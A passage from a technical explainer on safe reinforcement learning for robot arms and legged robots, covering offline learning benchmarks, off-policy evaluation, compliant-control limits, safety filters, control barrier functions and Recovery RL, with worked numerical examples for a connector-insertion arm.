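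Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Settings caused more variation than random differences between training runs in 92% of the cases they compared. With careful tuning, IQL overtook a rival that had ranked above it under published settings. About a quarter of random selections of ten datasets from the 57 continuous-control datasets produced a different winner from the full set.

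CQL came third on Atari games but last on continuous control, the category that includes robot arms and legs. Omi and colleagues also ran the original CQL code on their datasets and got similar scores, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. The 2020 paper had used different datasets, and other researchers have found CQL very sensitive to its settings. CQL still illustrates pessimism clearly, but its original results are not enough reason to choose it for a robot.

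ACT, the overall winner on continuous control, imitates recorded behaviour without using rewards and predicts short sequences of actions instead of one action at a time. It also did best on human demonstrations, where IQL and ReBRAC were much less competitive. That comparison rests on only seven datasets, but many robot recordings come from people, so imitation is a sensible baseline for the connector arm. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the recordings vary in quality and the rewards indicate which parts to copy.

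Omi and colleagues recommend trying 25 to 50 settings, and they tested each policy over 100 episodes. Doing the same on the connector arm would take 2,500 to 5,000 trials, or about 7 to 14 hours of movement with untested policies. Even in a simulator, a changed time limit or simulator version is enough to make scores incomparable, according to *Minari* (2026), which describes a shared format for offline datasets. The format stores a description of the original environment with each dataset so that others can rebuild it.

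### Pessimism about reward and caution about damage

CQL's pessimism applies to reward, so it makes the robot careful about damage only if the reward or a separate cost records that damage. In the earlier example, pessimism favoured the slow push because the operator had used it more often. Suppose the operator was instead in a hurry and used the harder push 80% of the time. With the same targets and the same half-and-half policy, CQL gives the harder push a value of 7.375 and the slow one 4.5. If the harder push bends pins and nobody recorded the damage, CQL has made the damaging action look better than it did before.

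Pessimism can also discourage a protective action. If an operator rarely had to pull back from a jammed socket, the recordings contain few examples of it, and CQL therefore penalises a policy that pulls back more often. Staying close to the recordings reduces damage only when the recorded behaviour was careful, and the water-carrying demonstrations of Balaji and colleagues often were not.

In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) found that some offline policies pushed a cube faster than the policy that had made the recordings. The reward at each moment depended on the cube's distance from its target, so policies that moved it there sooner received more total reward. The extra speed may have been harmless on their robots, which they had built for rough use, but on the connector arm it could increase the force at first contact.

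The simplest remedy is to add the missing cost to old recordings. If the log contains wrist forces, software can mark every step where the force exceeded 20 newtons. Gürtler and colleagues logged joint torques and fingertip forces, so other researchers could add a force limit to their data in the same way. This works only if the forces were recorded often enough to catch brief knocks. A log that contains only camera images may not show a bent pin until much later, if at all.

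### Learning offline with a cost budget

Once the recordings include a cost, the engineer can train two critics, one for reward and one for cost. Pessimism means a low estimate of reward but a high estimate of cost, so the CQL formula changes sign for the second critic:

Q_cost = target cost + α · (π/β − 1)

Suppose the slow push leads to an average of 0.1 violating steps per trial and the harder push to 0.5. The data shares are again 80% and 20%, the policy picks each push half the time, and α for the cost critic is 0.2. The cost critic estimates 0.025 for the slow push and 0.8 for the harder one. These average 0.41, while the true average is 0.3. With a budget of 0.35, the policy is within budget on the true average but over it on the pessimistic estimate. To meet the budget on the pessimistic estimate, the policy has to choose the slow push at least 56% of the time.

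The Lagrangian method can then balance the two critics. Its swings above the budget would cause violations on a live robot, but offline they damage nothing. But the cost is now estimated rather than measured, so if the cost critic underestimates it, nothing during training reveals the error.

This kind of pessimism can also underestimate the cost of individual actions. The slow push's estimated cost of 0.025 is lower than its true cost of 0.1, because the bound applies only to the policy's average. That may be acceptable for an expected-cost budget, but it is unsafe for a rule that checks actions one by one. Kumar and colleagues describe a stricter version of CQL that omits the term for the recorded actions. Applied to cost, it adds α · π/β, giving estimates of 0.225 for the slow push and 1.0 for the harder one, both above the true values. Conservative safety critics use related overestimates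 to predict failure while a robot practises.

#### Why the recordings need failures

A cost critic trained on recordings without any violations learns only to predict zero cost. Pessimism can still raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, but it does so for harmless and dangerous ones alike, so the policy has to avoid them all. Recordings of a few hard pushes that caused violations, along with others that did not, let the critic locate the boundary between safe and unsafe pushes more precisely.

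The absence of violations is also weak evidence of safety. If an operator completes 1,000 trials without a violation, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the operator's true violation rate is below about 0.3%. The recordings are even weaker evidence about a new policy that makes different movements.

Engineers can get examples of failure without ruining good parts by pressing scrap connectors until the pins bend, or by creating failures in a simulator, though its contact forces may be wrong. Near misses are also useful if the log stores the peak force in each trial. Readings of 17 or 18 newtons show which movements approach the limit, whereas a yes-or-no label would record only that they stayed below it.

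*SafeExplorer* points out that offline learning adds no new falls but relies on a dataset that involved failures when it was collected. If an operator bends pins in 1% of trials, recording 500 trials damages five connectors on average. A fair comparison with learning on the robot should count those five, unless the recordings already existed for another reason. The paper considers practice with a recovery controller preferable when building the controller takes fewer resources than collecting a dataset that covers the task well.

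Gürtler and colleagues kept most of the clumsy early learning off the real robots by first training policies in a simulator with domain randomisation. They then ran those policies on robots in closed housings to make the recordings. They still tested policies from 20 training runs on the real robots before choosing one. Offline training can also provide the cautious starting policy that Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, relies on when exploring.

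### Choosing a policy without running it

An engineer who has trained 20 policies with different settings needs to choose one before the arm moves. Critic estimates are unreliable for this choice because the policy with the highest estimate may be the one whose critic makes the largest errors, and policies trained by behaviour cloning have no critic. Offline policy evaluation therefore estimates each policy's performance separately, using the same recordings or a part of them set aside.

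**Fitted Q evaluation** trains a new critic for one fixed policy. The target is

target = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

The new critic's training target has no maximum over actions, since the policy already determines the next action. After training, the engineer averages the critic's values over the recorded starting states and ranks the policies by this average. Repeating the process with cost in place of reward estimates how many violations each policy will cause.

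Omi and colleagues cite an early study of 2,560 policies on ten continuous-control tasks, which found that fitted Q evaluation could often rank the policies without new trials. Jackson and colleagues note that this study covered only behaviour cloning and two critic-based methods, which newer algorithms have since overtaken. Fitted Q evaluation also still requires Q(s′, π(s′)), so if a policy chooses an action that isn't in the recordings, the new critic has to extrapolate just as the old one did.

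**Importance sampling** evaluates a policy by reweighting the recorded trials, without a critic. Suppose the operator recorded 100 single-push trials, with 80 slow pushes, of which 60% succeeded, and 20 harder ones, of which 70% succeeded. To evaluate a policy that picks each type half the time, each slow push gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each harder push 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted success rate is 65%, which is correct for this policy.

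The method becomes unreliable for long trials because the weights multiply at every step. If the arm makes the same choice ten times in a row, which takes one second, a trial's weight can be anywhere from 0.009 to about 9,500. A few trials then dominate the average, and 1,000 recordings carry about as much information as 12 trials of the new policy would. After two seconds, they carry less information than one such trial. *SafeExplorer* measured a similar problem in policy updates, where such weights produced variance up to 13 orders of magnitude higher than its own method did.

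Importance sampling also requires the probability that the recorded policy would take each action. If a human operator made the recordings, the engineer has to estimate these probabilities. If the recordings come from a controller that always makes the same movement in the same state, they contain no information about alternatives, and weighting can't supply it. Kumar and colleagues describe newer versions that weight whole states instead of sequences of actions. Their estimates usually vary less but introduce bias, and they too can depend on values for untried actions.

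Engineers often evaluate imitation policies by measuring how closely the predicted actions match recordings kept out of training. Averaging the error over all steps can be misleading. If 95 of the 100 movements in a connector-insertion trial are in free space, a policy can match those perfectly and still misjudge the five that press the connector in. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) is an attempt to make this kind of offline check more reliable for robot manipulation.

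#### Guarantees of improvement

Some methods come with a proof that the new policy will be at least nearly as good as the recorded one. For CQL, Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

J(new policy) ≥ J(recorded policy) − ζ

where J is the expected discounted reward and ζ is a margin for error. One part of ζ grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The error part also shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings in each state, so halving it takes four times as much data. For a camera-guided arm that hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, the formula cannot give a useful number. Kim and Oh claim a stronger result for their method, performance at least equal to that of the recorded policy.

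Both guarantees concern reward, not damage. If the operator bent a pin in 5% of trials, a policy that matches the operator's reward may bend pins just as often, or more often if it has found a faster way to seat the connector. Limiting damage would require a similar bound on how often the policy causes it, and that bound is loose when the recordings contain few examples of damage.

#### When a few real trials mislead

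Offline estimates usually leave several candidate policies, which the engineer then has to run. Jackson and colleagues found that a few runs can make the choice worse. Some of their policies had a lower average score than others but a higher best score. During the first round of tests, the chance of choosing one of these "distractor" policies increased as more policies were tested.

For example, suppose one policy always scores 80, while four erratic ones score 95 half the time and 40 the rest, for an average of 67.5. If the engineer runs each policy once and picks the one with the highest score, there is a 94% chance it will be erratic. On the connector arm, a score of 40 might represent a bent pin, so the engineer should repeat each test and compare the worst results as well as the averages. Starting at low speed with scrap connectors keeps these tests cheap.

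### Offline learning on real robots

In 2023, Gürtler and colleagues benchmarked offline learning on physical robots with enough data to compare methods properly. Their TriFinger robot uses three fingers, each with three joints, to handle a cube inside a bowl-shaped arena. The two tasks are pushing the cube to within 2 cm of a target, and lifting and turning it to match a target position and orientation. Each pushing dataset contains 16 hours of recordings from the real robots, and each lifting dataset contains 20 hours.

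The team recorded data from an expert policy and from a weaker one with added noise. One dataset mixes the two in equal parts, and another, half the size, contains only the expert trials from that mixture. Comparing them separates the effect of including weaker trials from the effect of having fewer expert ones. Besides behaviour cloning, CQL and IQL, the team tested CRR and AWAC, which use a critic to copy recorded actions selectively. The table gives success rates on the real robots, averaged over five training runs with mostly default settings.

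| Task and recordings | Recorded policy | Behaviour cloning | CRR | AWAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, expert | 92% | 74% | 87% | 80% | 75% | 54% |
| Push, half of the expert data | 92% | 66% | 78% | 76% | 70% | 48% |
| Push, weak and expert | 51% | 48% | 84% | 69% | 68% | 14% |
| Lift, expert | 66% | 27% | 57% | 24% | 29% | 0% |
| Lift, half of the expert data | 68% | 15% | 38% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
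| Lift, weak and expert | 40% | 2% | 17% | 3% | 11% | 0% |

On the pushing task, offline reinforcement learning improved on its training data. CRR learned from recordings that succeeded only half the time, and its policy succeeded in 84% of attempts, while behaviour cloning could not exceed the average performance in its data. On the lifting task, no method matched the recorded policy. Adding weak trials to the same expert data cut CRR's success rate from 38% to 17%, so CRR did not filter out the bad examples even though the data included rewards. CQL almost never succeeded at lifting, even after the team tried to tune it.

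Tuning in simulation helped some methods. Settings chosen on a simulated lifting dataset raised IQL from 29% to 48% on the real expert recordings but changed CRR little. The learned policies still fell further short of the expert on the real robots than in simulation. When the team doubled the simulated sensor noise, performance fell only slowly, so noise alone could not explain the difference. The team suspected that complex contacts and the flexing of soft fingertips contributed, and these would also matter for pressing a connector into a socket.

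The learned policies transferred well between robots of the same design, with no significant difference in performance on a robot that had contributed no data. The lifting recordings also contained more useful behaviour than the algorithms extracted from them. The cube reached its target pose at some point in 87% of the expert episodes but was still there at the end in only 66%. An algorithm that combined the successful parts of different trials might do better than the expert.

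*Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023) describes a competition in learning dexterous manipulation from offline data on real hardware. It cites a method that filters the recordings before training, which addresses the weakness that the lifting results exposed. The evaluations by Jackson and colleagues and by Omi and colleagues are much larger but used only simulation, so they cannot show whether the newer algorithms have closed the gap on contact tasks. The success rates in the TriFinger benchmark also don't measure damage, so a policy that lifts the cube reliably may still wear out the fingers. Some later systems, such as *RL-100* (2025), use reinforcement learning on the real robot to improve manipulation further.

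## Limiting what any single action can do

A policy trained on recordings can still choose a movement that appears in none of them. The engineer therefore limits what each command can do, whatever the network outputs, before the policy moves a real arm. The simplest limits belong in the robot's low-level controller and require no prediction. A safety filter uses a model to predict the result of each proposed action and checks that it is safe. It can allow more movement than a fixed limit, but it fails when the model is wrong.

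### Limits in the low-level controller

A learned policy usually sends targets, such as a gripper position, to a faster controller that turns them into motor torques. In *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a free software package for reinforcement learning on real arms, the policy acts ten times a second and the controller runs a thousand times a second. Each action therefore lasts for 100 controller steps, and a limit in the controller applies at every step.

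For the connector arm, the engineer might confine the gripper to a box 10 cm wide around the socket and keep each joint a few degrees from its end stops. The controller moves any target outside the box to the nearest point inside it. It also smooths the targets to reduce wear from exploration noise.

A torque cap limits how hard each motor can push, but it limits contact force only crudely because the motor also carries the arm's weight. Suppose a joint half a metre from the gripper has a cap of 10 newton-metres, which corresponds to 20 newtons at the gripper. If the arm weighs 3 kg and its centre of mass is 0.3 m from the joint, gravity exerts almost 9 newton-metres on the joint. The gripper can then lift with only about 2 newtons but press down with about 38.

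### Compliant control and the spring formula

Impedance control makes the gripper behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target:

F = k · e + b · ė

Here e is the offset between the target and the gripper's actual position, ė is how fast that offset changes, k is the stiffness and b is the damping. The full controller adds terms for the arm's dynamics. If the gripper is pressing on something solid and neither the gripper nor the target is moving, only the spring force k · e remains.

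The policy can still cause damage by placing the target far inside a solid object. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target 10 cm below the surface produces 100 newtons. The remedy in SERL is to clamp the offset so that e never exceeds a maximum Δ. For the 20-newton limit on the connector pins,

Δ = 20 N ÷ 1,000 N/m = 0.02 m

so the target may be at most 2 cm ahead of the gripper. With a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, the maximum would be 4 mm. An offset of 1.5 cm at the lower stiffness is a sensible choice for this task, since it gives 15 newtons, which is enough to seat a connector that needs 12.

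This calculation covers only the spring. Luo and colleagues give the full bound as k · Δ + 2b · Δ · f, where f is the controller's frequency. The second term allows for an offset that flips from one extreme to the other in a single controller step. With a damping of 50 newton-seconds per metre and a frequency of 1,000 Hz, that term comes to 2,000 newtons. Smoothed targets keep the real force far lower, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee a limit of 20 newtons.

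The clamp also does not limit the force of the first impact, which depends on the arm's speed and mass. A simple estimate of the peak force is speed × √(mass × contact stiffness). If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 2 kg and the contact has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the peak is about 14 newtons at 0.1 m/s and 35 newtons at 0.25 m/s. The arm therefore also needs a speed limit near the socket. Zhang and colleagues describe another safeguard, the energy tank, which tracks the energy the controller puts into the arm and restricts further pushing once the allotted energy is used up.

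#### Why SERL clamps the offset in the fast controller

Limiting the size of the policy's actions would also keep the target close to the gripper, but it would make learning very slow. Luo and colleagues note that delicate parts such as circuit boards may need a Δ of only micrometres, and a policy that moved in such small steps would take too long to reach the socket.

The fast controller avoids this problem because it applies the clamp relative to the gripper's current position. In free space the gripper follows the target, so with a Δ of 0.2 mm the target can advance up to 20 mm during the 100 controller steps of one action. When the gripper meets a surface and stops, the target can get only 0.2 mm ahead of it. The controller needs no force sensor, which Luo and colleagues consider an advantage because such sensors can be noisy and hard to calibrate.

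They tested the package on a Franka Panda arm with images from two cameras and 20 human demonstrations per task. The arm learned to insert a component into a circuit board in 20 minutes and to route a cable through a clip in 31 minutes, and each final policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. Behaviour cloning from 100 demonstrations succeeded about a tenth as often on the insertion task. A team at another university used the package to train a peg-insertion policy in 19 minutes, and it also succeeded in all 100 trials.

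Luo and colleagues call the clamp crucial for learning contact tasks. They report success and speed, but no count of bent pins and no comparison run without the clamp. Their results show that an arm can learn quickly under such a limit, but not how much damage the limit prevents. A later system, HIL-SERL, adds human corrections during training.

### Restricted movements for walking robots

Legged robots often use the same spring-and-damper law at each joint, with the policy choosing target angles. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) used this arrangement to teach a Unitree A1 quadruped to walk without any training in simulation. The policy could move one joint in each leg at most 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from a default standing pose, and the other two at most 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees).

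The robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces: a floor covered with foam tiles, a memory foam mattress, loose bark, a lawn and a hiking trail. Training began with about a minute of random actions inside the permitted range. On the foam-covered floor, the team repeated the experiment four times and the robot learned each time.

The evidence for restricting the range comes from simulation, where the robot made no progress with the full range of joint angles but learned reliably with the restricted range and still reached the target speed. The centre of the range also mattered. In early tests on the real robot, Smith and colleagues found that changing the default pose from the one they had used in simulation led to fewer failures.

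The restriction did not prevent falls. A separate policy stood the robot up after each fall, and the robot had a protective shell. The experiment therefore supports restricting actions mainly as a way to speed up learning, with less thrashing as a side benefit.

A fixed range also limits how well the robot can eventually walk. *Grow Your Limits* (Smith, Cao and Levine, 2023), a follow-up on a different quadruped, the Unitree Go1, started with small movements and gradually allowed larger ones. A learned model predicted the result of each action, and when its error passed a threshold, the algorithm cut the permitted range by 10%. The limit was a penalty during training, so the policy could still exceed it. After about 80 minutes of practice, the robot was 1.4 times as fast as one trained with the fixed range. On harder ground, such as a ramp and thick grass, it was about twice as fast on average.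 The paper aimed for efficient learning and claimed no formal safety guarantee.

Smoothing involves a similar compromise. In the simulations for *A Walk in the Park*, a low-pass filter on the targets slowed learning because the effect of an action then depended on earlier actions. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) found that without smoothing, early policies made jittery movements that endangered the robot and disrupted its speed estimates. They used a filter that smooths slow movements heavily and fast ones very little, and their 12 kg robot learned to walk in 8 minutes.

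Bohlinger and colleagues also tested a more restrictive design in simulation, in which a built-in rhythm makes the robot trot on the spot and the policy only adjusts where the feet go. With this design, the robot never fell during training but reached only 0.75 m/s. When the policy chose the joint angles itself, the robot reached 1.5 m/s but fell several times.

### Filters that correct an action

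A fixed range treats every situation alike, so a movement that is harmless in free space and damaging near the socket gets the same limit in both places. A safety filter takes the situation into account. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common form of the calculation, which chooses the permitted action u closest to the policy's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the safety condition

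The main types of filter differ in how they define the safety condition and how far ahead they look.

#### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned the safety condition from data. Their model predicts a measured quantity, such as force, one step ahead:

next value ≈ current value + g(s) · a

A neural network takes the state s as input and outputs g(s), an estimate of how much each component of the action a changes the quantity. Because the prediction is linear in the action, a short formula gives the smallest correction to the action.

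Suppose the wrist sensor on the connector arm reads 14 newtons. The network estimates that moving the target 1 cm down adds 10 newtons and moving it 1 cm towards the side of the socket adds 5. The policy proposes moving 1 cm straight down, for a predicted force of 24 newtons, which is 4 newtons over the 20-newton limit. The filter divides this excess by 10² + 5² = 125 to get 0.032. It then subtracts 0.032 × 10 = 0.32 cm from the downward movement and 0.032 × 5 = 0.16 cm from the sideways movement. The arm therefore moves its target 0.68 cm down and 0.16 cm away from the side, and the predicted force is 20 newtons.

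Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. They trained ten policies per task with the layer and recorded no violations. Policies trained with a penalty for being near the walls, but without the layer, kept hitting them. However, the layer had a margin, so it began to correct actions before the object reached a wall.

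The model learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and an episode ended early if the object hit a wall. On a real arm, those collisions would count as damage.

Dalal and colleagues found that a more accurate model did not always make a better filter. When they collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model's prediction error was lower than with varied actions, but the filter protected less well. The short formula also assumes that only one limit matters at a time. If the arm is close to both a force limit and a joint limit, correcting for one can violate the other.

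#### Shields

Some safety rules concern the order of events. For example, after a jam the connector arm should withdraw before pressing again. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) expresses such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, and automatically builds a filter from them.

The method generally starts with a simplified model that has a finite number of states, such as "searching", "aligned", "jammed" and "broken". An algorithm marks "broken" as unsafe. It then marks every state in which all available actions might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. While the robot runs, the shield blocks any action that might lead to a marked state. If pressing in the jammed state can break the connector but withdrawing can't, the shield blocks the press and allows the withdrawal.

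The guarantee covers only the simplified model. If the software mistakes a jam for an aligned connector, the shield will allow the damaging push. According to the 2017 paper, the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of unsafe actions. In the paper's experiments, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones.

#### Predictive filters

An action can be harmless for one step and still make a collision unavoidable. Suppose a gripper is 0.10 m from a wall and approaching at 0.5 m/s, a safety filter checks actions every 0.1 seconds, and the arm can brake at 2 m/s². After one more step at this speed, the gripper is still 0.05 m from the wall, so a one-step check accepts the action. But stopping then takes 0.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.0625 m, so the gripper will hit the wall.

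A predictive filter predicts several steps ahead to check whether an action is safe. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses a model of the robot to check whether the system can still stay within its limits after each proposed action, and changes the action if it can't. The model is built from data and accounts for its own uncertainty. Solving this planning problem at every step takes much more computation than the safety layer's formula.

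### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function slows the robot smoothly as it approaches a limit. The engineer defines a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter then requires

ḣ ≥ −α · h

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. For the gripper and the wall, h can be the distance between them. With α = 2 per second, the gripper may approach at no more than twice the distance per second. At 0.10 m the maximum is 0.2 m/s, so the filter cuts a command of 0.5 m/s to 0.2. At 0.05 m the maximum is 0.1 m/s.

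If the filter updates every 0.1 seconds, the remaining distance shrinks by at most 20% per step. After ten steps the distance is about 1.1 cm, and it never reaches zero. If the filter updated only every 0.6 seconds, the gripper would travel 0.12 m at the first permitted speed and hit the wall. The calculation assumes that the arm reaches the commanded speed immediately. If the arm responds slowly, the barrier has to account for speed and braking.

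If the distance sensor reads 2 cm too high, the filter still allows an approach at 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 m/s when the gripper touches the wall. For the 2 kg arm in the earlier example, the force of an impact at that speed peaks at only about 6 newtons. The larger problem is that the reading stays at 2 cm after contact, so the filter keeps allowing the target to advance at 0.04 m/s. After half a second the target is 2 cm inside the wall, which gives a spring force of 20 newtons. Only the clamp on the offset keeps the force from rising further.

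The engineer can subtract the largest expected error from the reading, which reduces the permitted speed to 0.16 m/s when the measured distance is 0.10 m. If the sensor is correct, the gripper stops 2 cm short of the wall. This margin works for avoiding obstacles, but the connector has to touch the socket, so its barrier must limit contact force instead of distance.

### CBF-RL: training with a filter and removing it later

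A filter that stays on after training needs accurate measurements and computing power at every step. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used barrier functions during training so that the final policy could work without a filter. A filter corrected each unsafe action the policy proposed during training, and the reward included a penalty for proposing it.

The penalty is the sum of two terms. The first is the amount by which the proposed action breaks the barrier condition, and the second grows smoothly with the size of the correction. For the gripper with a proposed speed of 0.5 m/s and a limit of 0.2 m/s, the first term is −0.3. With the settings from the paper's navigation task, the second is also about −0.3, for a total of −0.6 before weighting. A proposal within the limit has no penalty.

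To separate the effects, Yang and colleagues trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often each policy succeeded.

| Used in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

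The policy trained with only the filter depended on it completely, and without it did worse than a policy trained with no safety measures. The penalty accounts for most of the success without a filter. Policies trained with both measures succeeded 92.7% of the time, against 91.9% with the penalty alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap widened when the team added random disturbances to the robot's movement, to 91.7% against 87.6%. Even the best policy failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it.

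The team then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, entirely in simulation, using domain randomisation and 4,096 simulated copies at once, so all the exploration, filtering and training falls happened there. On the real robot, the finished policies ran without a filter and did not learn further. The robot walked around obstacles located by a camera, even when commanded to walk straight at them, and climbed stairs without seeing them. A robot using the policy trained with CBF-RL climbed steps 0.3 m high, while one using a policy trained without it caught its feet and stumbled.

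These hardware tests are demonstrations without reported success rates. They show that behaviour learned under a simulated filter can transfer to a real humanoid, but not that a real robot could explore safely this way. Removing the filter also removes its guarantee, because nothing then checks the network's actions.

### How filters fail

#### The model is wrong

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. For example, a force model may predict 18 newtons when a dirty socket produces 26. The filter then approves the action, so a log of its corrections contains nothing unusual.

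The engineer can detect prediction errors by comparing each prediction with the next measurement. A sudden increase in error suggests a new situation, such as a different connector, and a gradual increase suggests wear. The safety margin should be larger than the usual prediction error, and the software can slow the robot when the error exceeds that margin, much as *Grow Your Limits* reduces the range of joint angles.

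#### No permitted action is left

Sometimes every available action breaks a limit. The gripper 5 cm from the wall at 0.5 m/s, for instance, will hit it even under full braking. Two limits can also conflict, as when an arm has to retreat from a person but a joint is already at the end of its range. In software, this appears as an optimisation problem with no solution, and the engineer has to decide in advance what the robot does then. Stopping is not always safe. A walking robot that freezes mid-stride falls over, and an arm that holds its position in a jammed socket keeps pressing.

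Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second planning problem that always has a solution. It lets the system exceed the limits but penalises the excess, which steers the system back to states where the original filter works. They demonstrate this with numerical examples. Another option is to hand control to a backup policy for many steps.

#### The learner never sees the results of its own proposals

If the filter cuts a command of 0.5 m/s to 0.2, it also cuts a command of 5 m/s to 0.2. Both lead to the same movement and the same reward, so the learning algorithm gets no signal favoring the milder one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. One sign of aliasing is that the filter corrects as many actions late in training as at the start. Another is that performance drops sharply when the filter is off, as in the CBF-RL test.

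When a safety filter reduces a robot's proposed speed near a wall from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s, the learning algorithm can record either speed with the result. If it records 0.5 m/s, the critic learns that this speed is harmless near a wall, which is true only while the filter is on. If it records 0.2 m/s, the critic learns the correct effect of that speed but nothing about the proposed one. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists several penalties that earlier researchers used to discourage unsafe proposals, including a fixed amount per correction and an amount proportional to the correction's size.

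Aliasing matters less if the filter stays on permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner can eventually perform as well as any policy that obeys the same limits, provided the filter blocks every unsafe action and restricts the robot no more than necessary. The barrier in the wall example is too restrictive to meet this condition. With a 0.1-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², an arm 0.10 m from the wall could approach at about 0.46 m/s and still stop in time, but the barrier allows only 0.2 m/s.

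The air hockey robot described by Liu avoids corrections by defining actions as directions of movement that respect the limits. The policy's influence on motion towards a limit shrinks to zero as the robot approaches that limit. The robot's 21 constraints kept the mallet on the table, the elbow and wrist clear of the table, and the joints within their ranges. The robot can therefore carry out any action the policy chooses, but the engineer has to know both the constraints and the robot's dynamics in advance.

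## Predicting failure and handing control to a backup policy

A safety filter needs a formula or model of the danger, and for many kinds of damage nobody can write one. For example, a connector might jam only when a slight tilt, a worn latch and a fast approach coincide, and the robot arm may have little more than camera images to detect them. A safety critic instead uses examples of failure to learn to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a violation. When the estimated risk gets too high, the software hands control to a backup policy, such as one that pulls the connector back out of the socket.

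### How a safety critic works

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a safety critic with this Bellman equation:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · average of Q_risk(s′, a′)

Here c is 1 if the state s is already a violation and 0 otherwise. The average is over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ the robot takes there. A violation ends the trial, so the factor (1 − c) removes everything after it. If the risk discount γ_risk is 1, Q_risk is the probability that the trial will end in a violation. A lower γ_risk gives more weight to violations that would happen soon.

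Suppose γ_risk is 0.8. A state with bent pins has a value of 1, and a push that is certain to bend them at the next step has a value of 0.8. If a sideways nudge leads to that push a quarter of the time and is otherwise harmless, its value is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.16. Risk spreads backwards from the violation, just as value spreads backwards from the click in an ordinary critic.

Before each action, the software compares the estimate with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.10, it would block the nudge. The threshold and the discount together determine how early the backup policy takes over. In their main experiment on a real robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a value of 0.55⁵ = 0.0503, just above the threshold, while one six steps away has a value of 0.028. The backup policy therefore has about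 five steps to prevent a collision. With a discount of 0.8, it would have 13. But the team found that too high a discount spreads the estimated danger over so many states that the critic's estimates barely distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

### Recovery RL

Recovery RL trains two policies. The task policy learns only to maximize reward, and the backup policy, which the paper calls the recovery policy, learns only to lower the safety critic's estimate.

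Both the safety critic and the backup policy train on recorded violations before the task policy takes its first step. These recordings do not have to show the task succeeding. For the navigation tasks, the team made them by starting the robot in random places and steering it into the nearest obstacle.

Once practice begins, the task policy proposes an action at each step and the critic estimates its risk. The robot carries out that action unless the estimate exceeds the threshold, in which case it carries out the backup policy's action. All three networks keep learning from the results.

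#### Relabelling the action

Suppose the connector has jammed and the task policy proposes another push. The safety critic's estimate of the risk of failure is too high, so the backup policy withdraws the gripper by 2 mm instead. The algorithm stores this step twice. The safety critic and the backup policy learn from a record of the withdrawal the arm executed. The task policy's record contains the proposed push, paired with the state that resulted from the withdrawal, 2 mm further out.

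The second record is included deliberately, to teach the task policy that proposing a push here only wastes time. Without it, the task policy would have no data on what happens after its own proposal and might keep proposing the push indefinitely. When Thananjeyan and colleagues turned relabelling off, the robot rarely completed the task. However, as with a safety filter, the task policy's proposals may be dangerous if someone later removes the backup.

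#### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

In three of the six simulated tasks, a point moved around obstacles. The fourth was a maze seen through a camera, and in the other two, a gripper had to lift one block without toppling others. In one of the block tasks, a second arm also moved in and out of the workspace. The team compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and five safe learning methods, including the Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty in the reward, and ran each algorithm ten times.

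The Recovery RL paper scores each method by its ratio of successes to violations during training, after adding 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The other methods often completed the task about as many times but with many more violations.

A ratio can hide large differences in the number of accidents. A policy that seats 9 connectors and bends no pins has the same ratio, 10, as one that seats 999 and bends the pins of 99. The paper shows the separate totals only as curves. The curves support the general result, but Recovery RL completed the task with the moving arm less often than the next best method.

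The physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot with expensive, delicate arms. The robot had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio was three times the next best method's, but the team compared it with only two others, the unconstrained learner and the Lagrangian method, and ran each only three times. Recovery RL also did better than both in a second test, where the robot had to avoid an invisible zone.

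These ratios exclude violations in the recordings. The table lists those violations, along with the share of later violations that happened while the backup policy was already in control. Ranges in the table cover two versions of the backup policy. One is a network trained directly on the critic's estimates, and the other plans ahead with a learned model.

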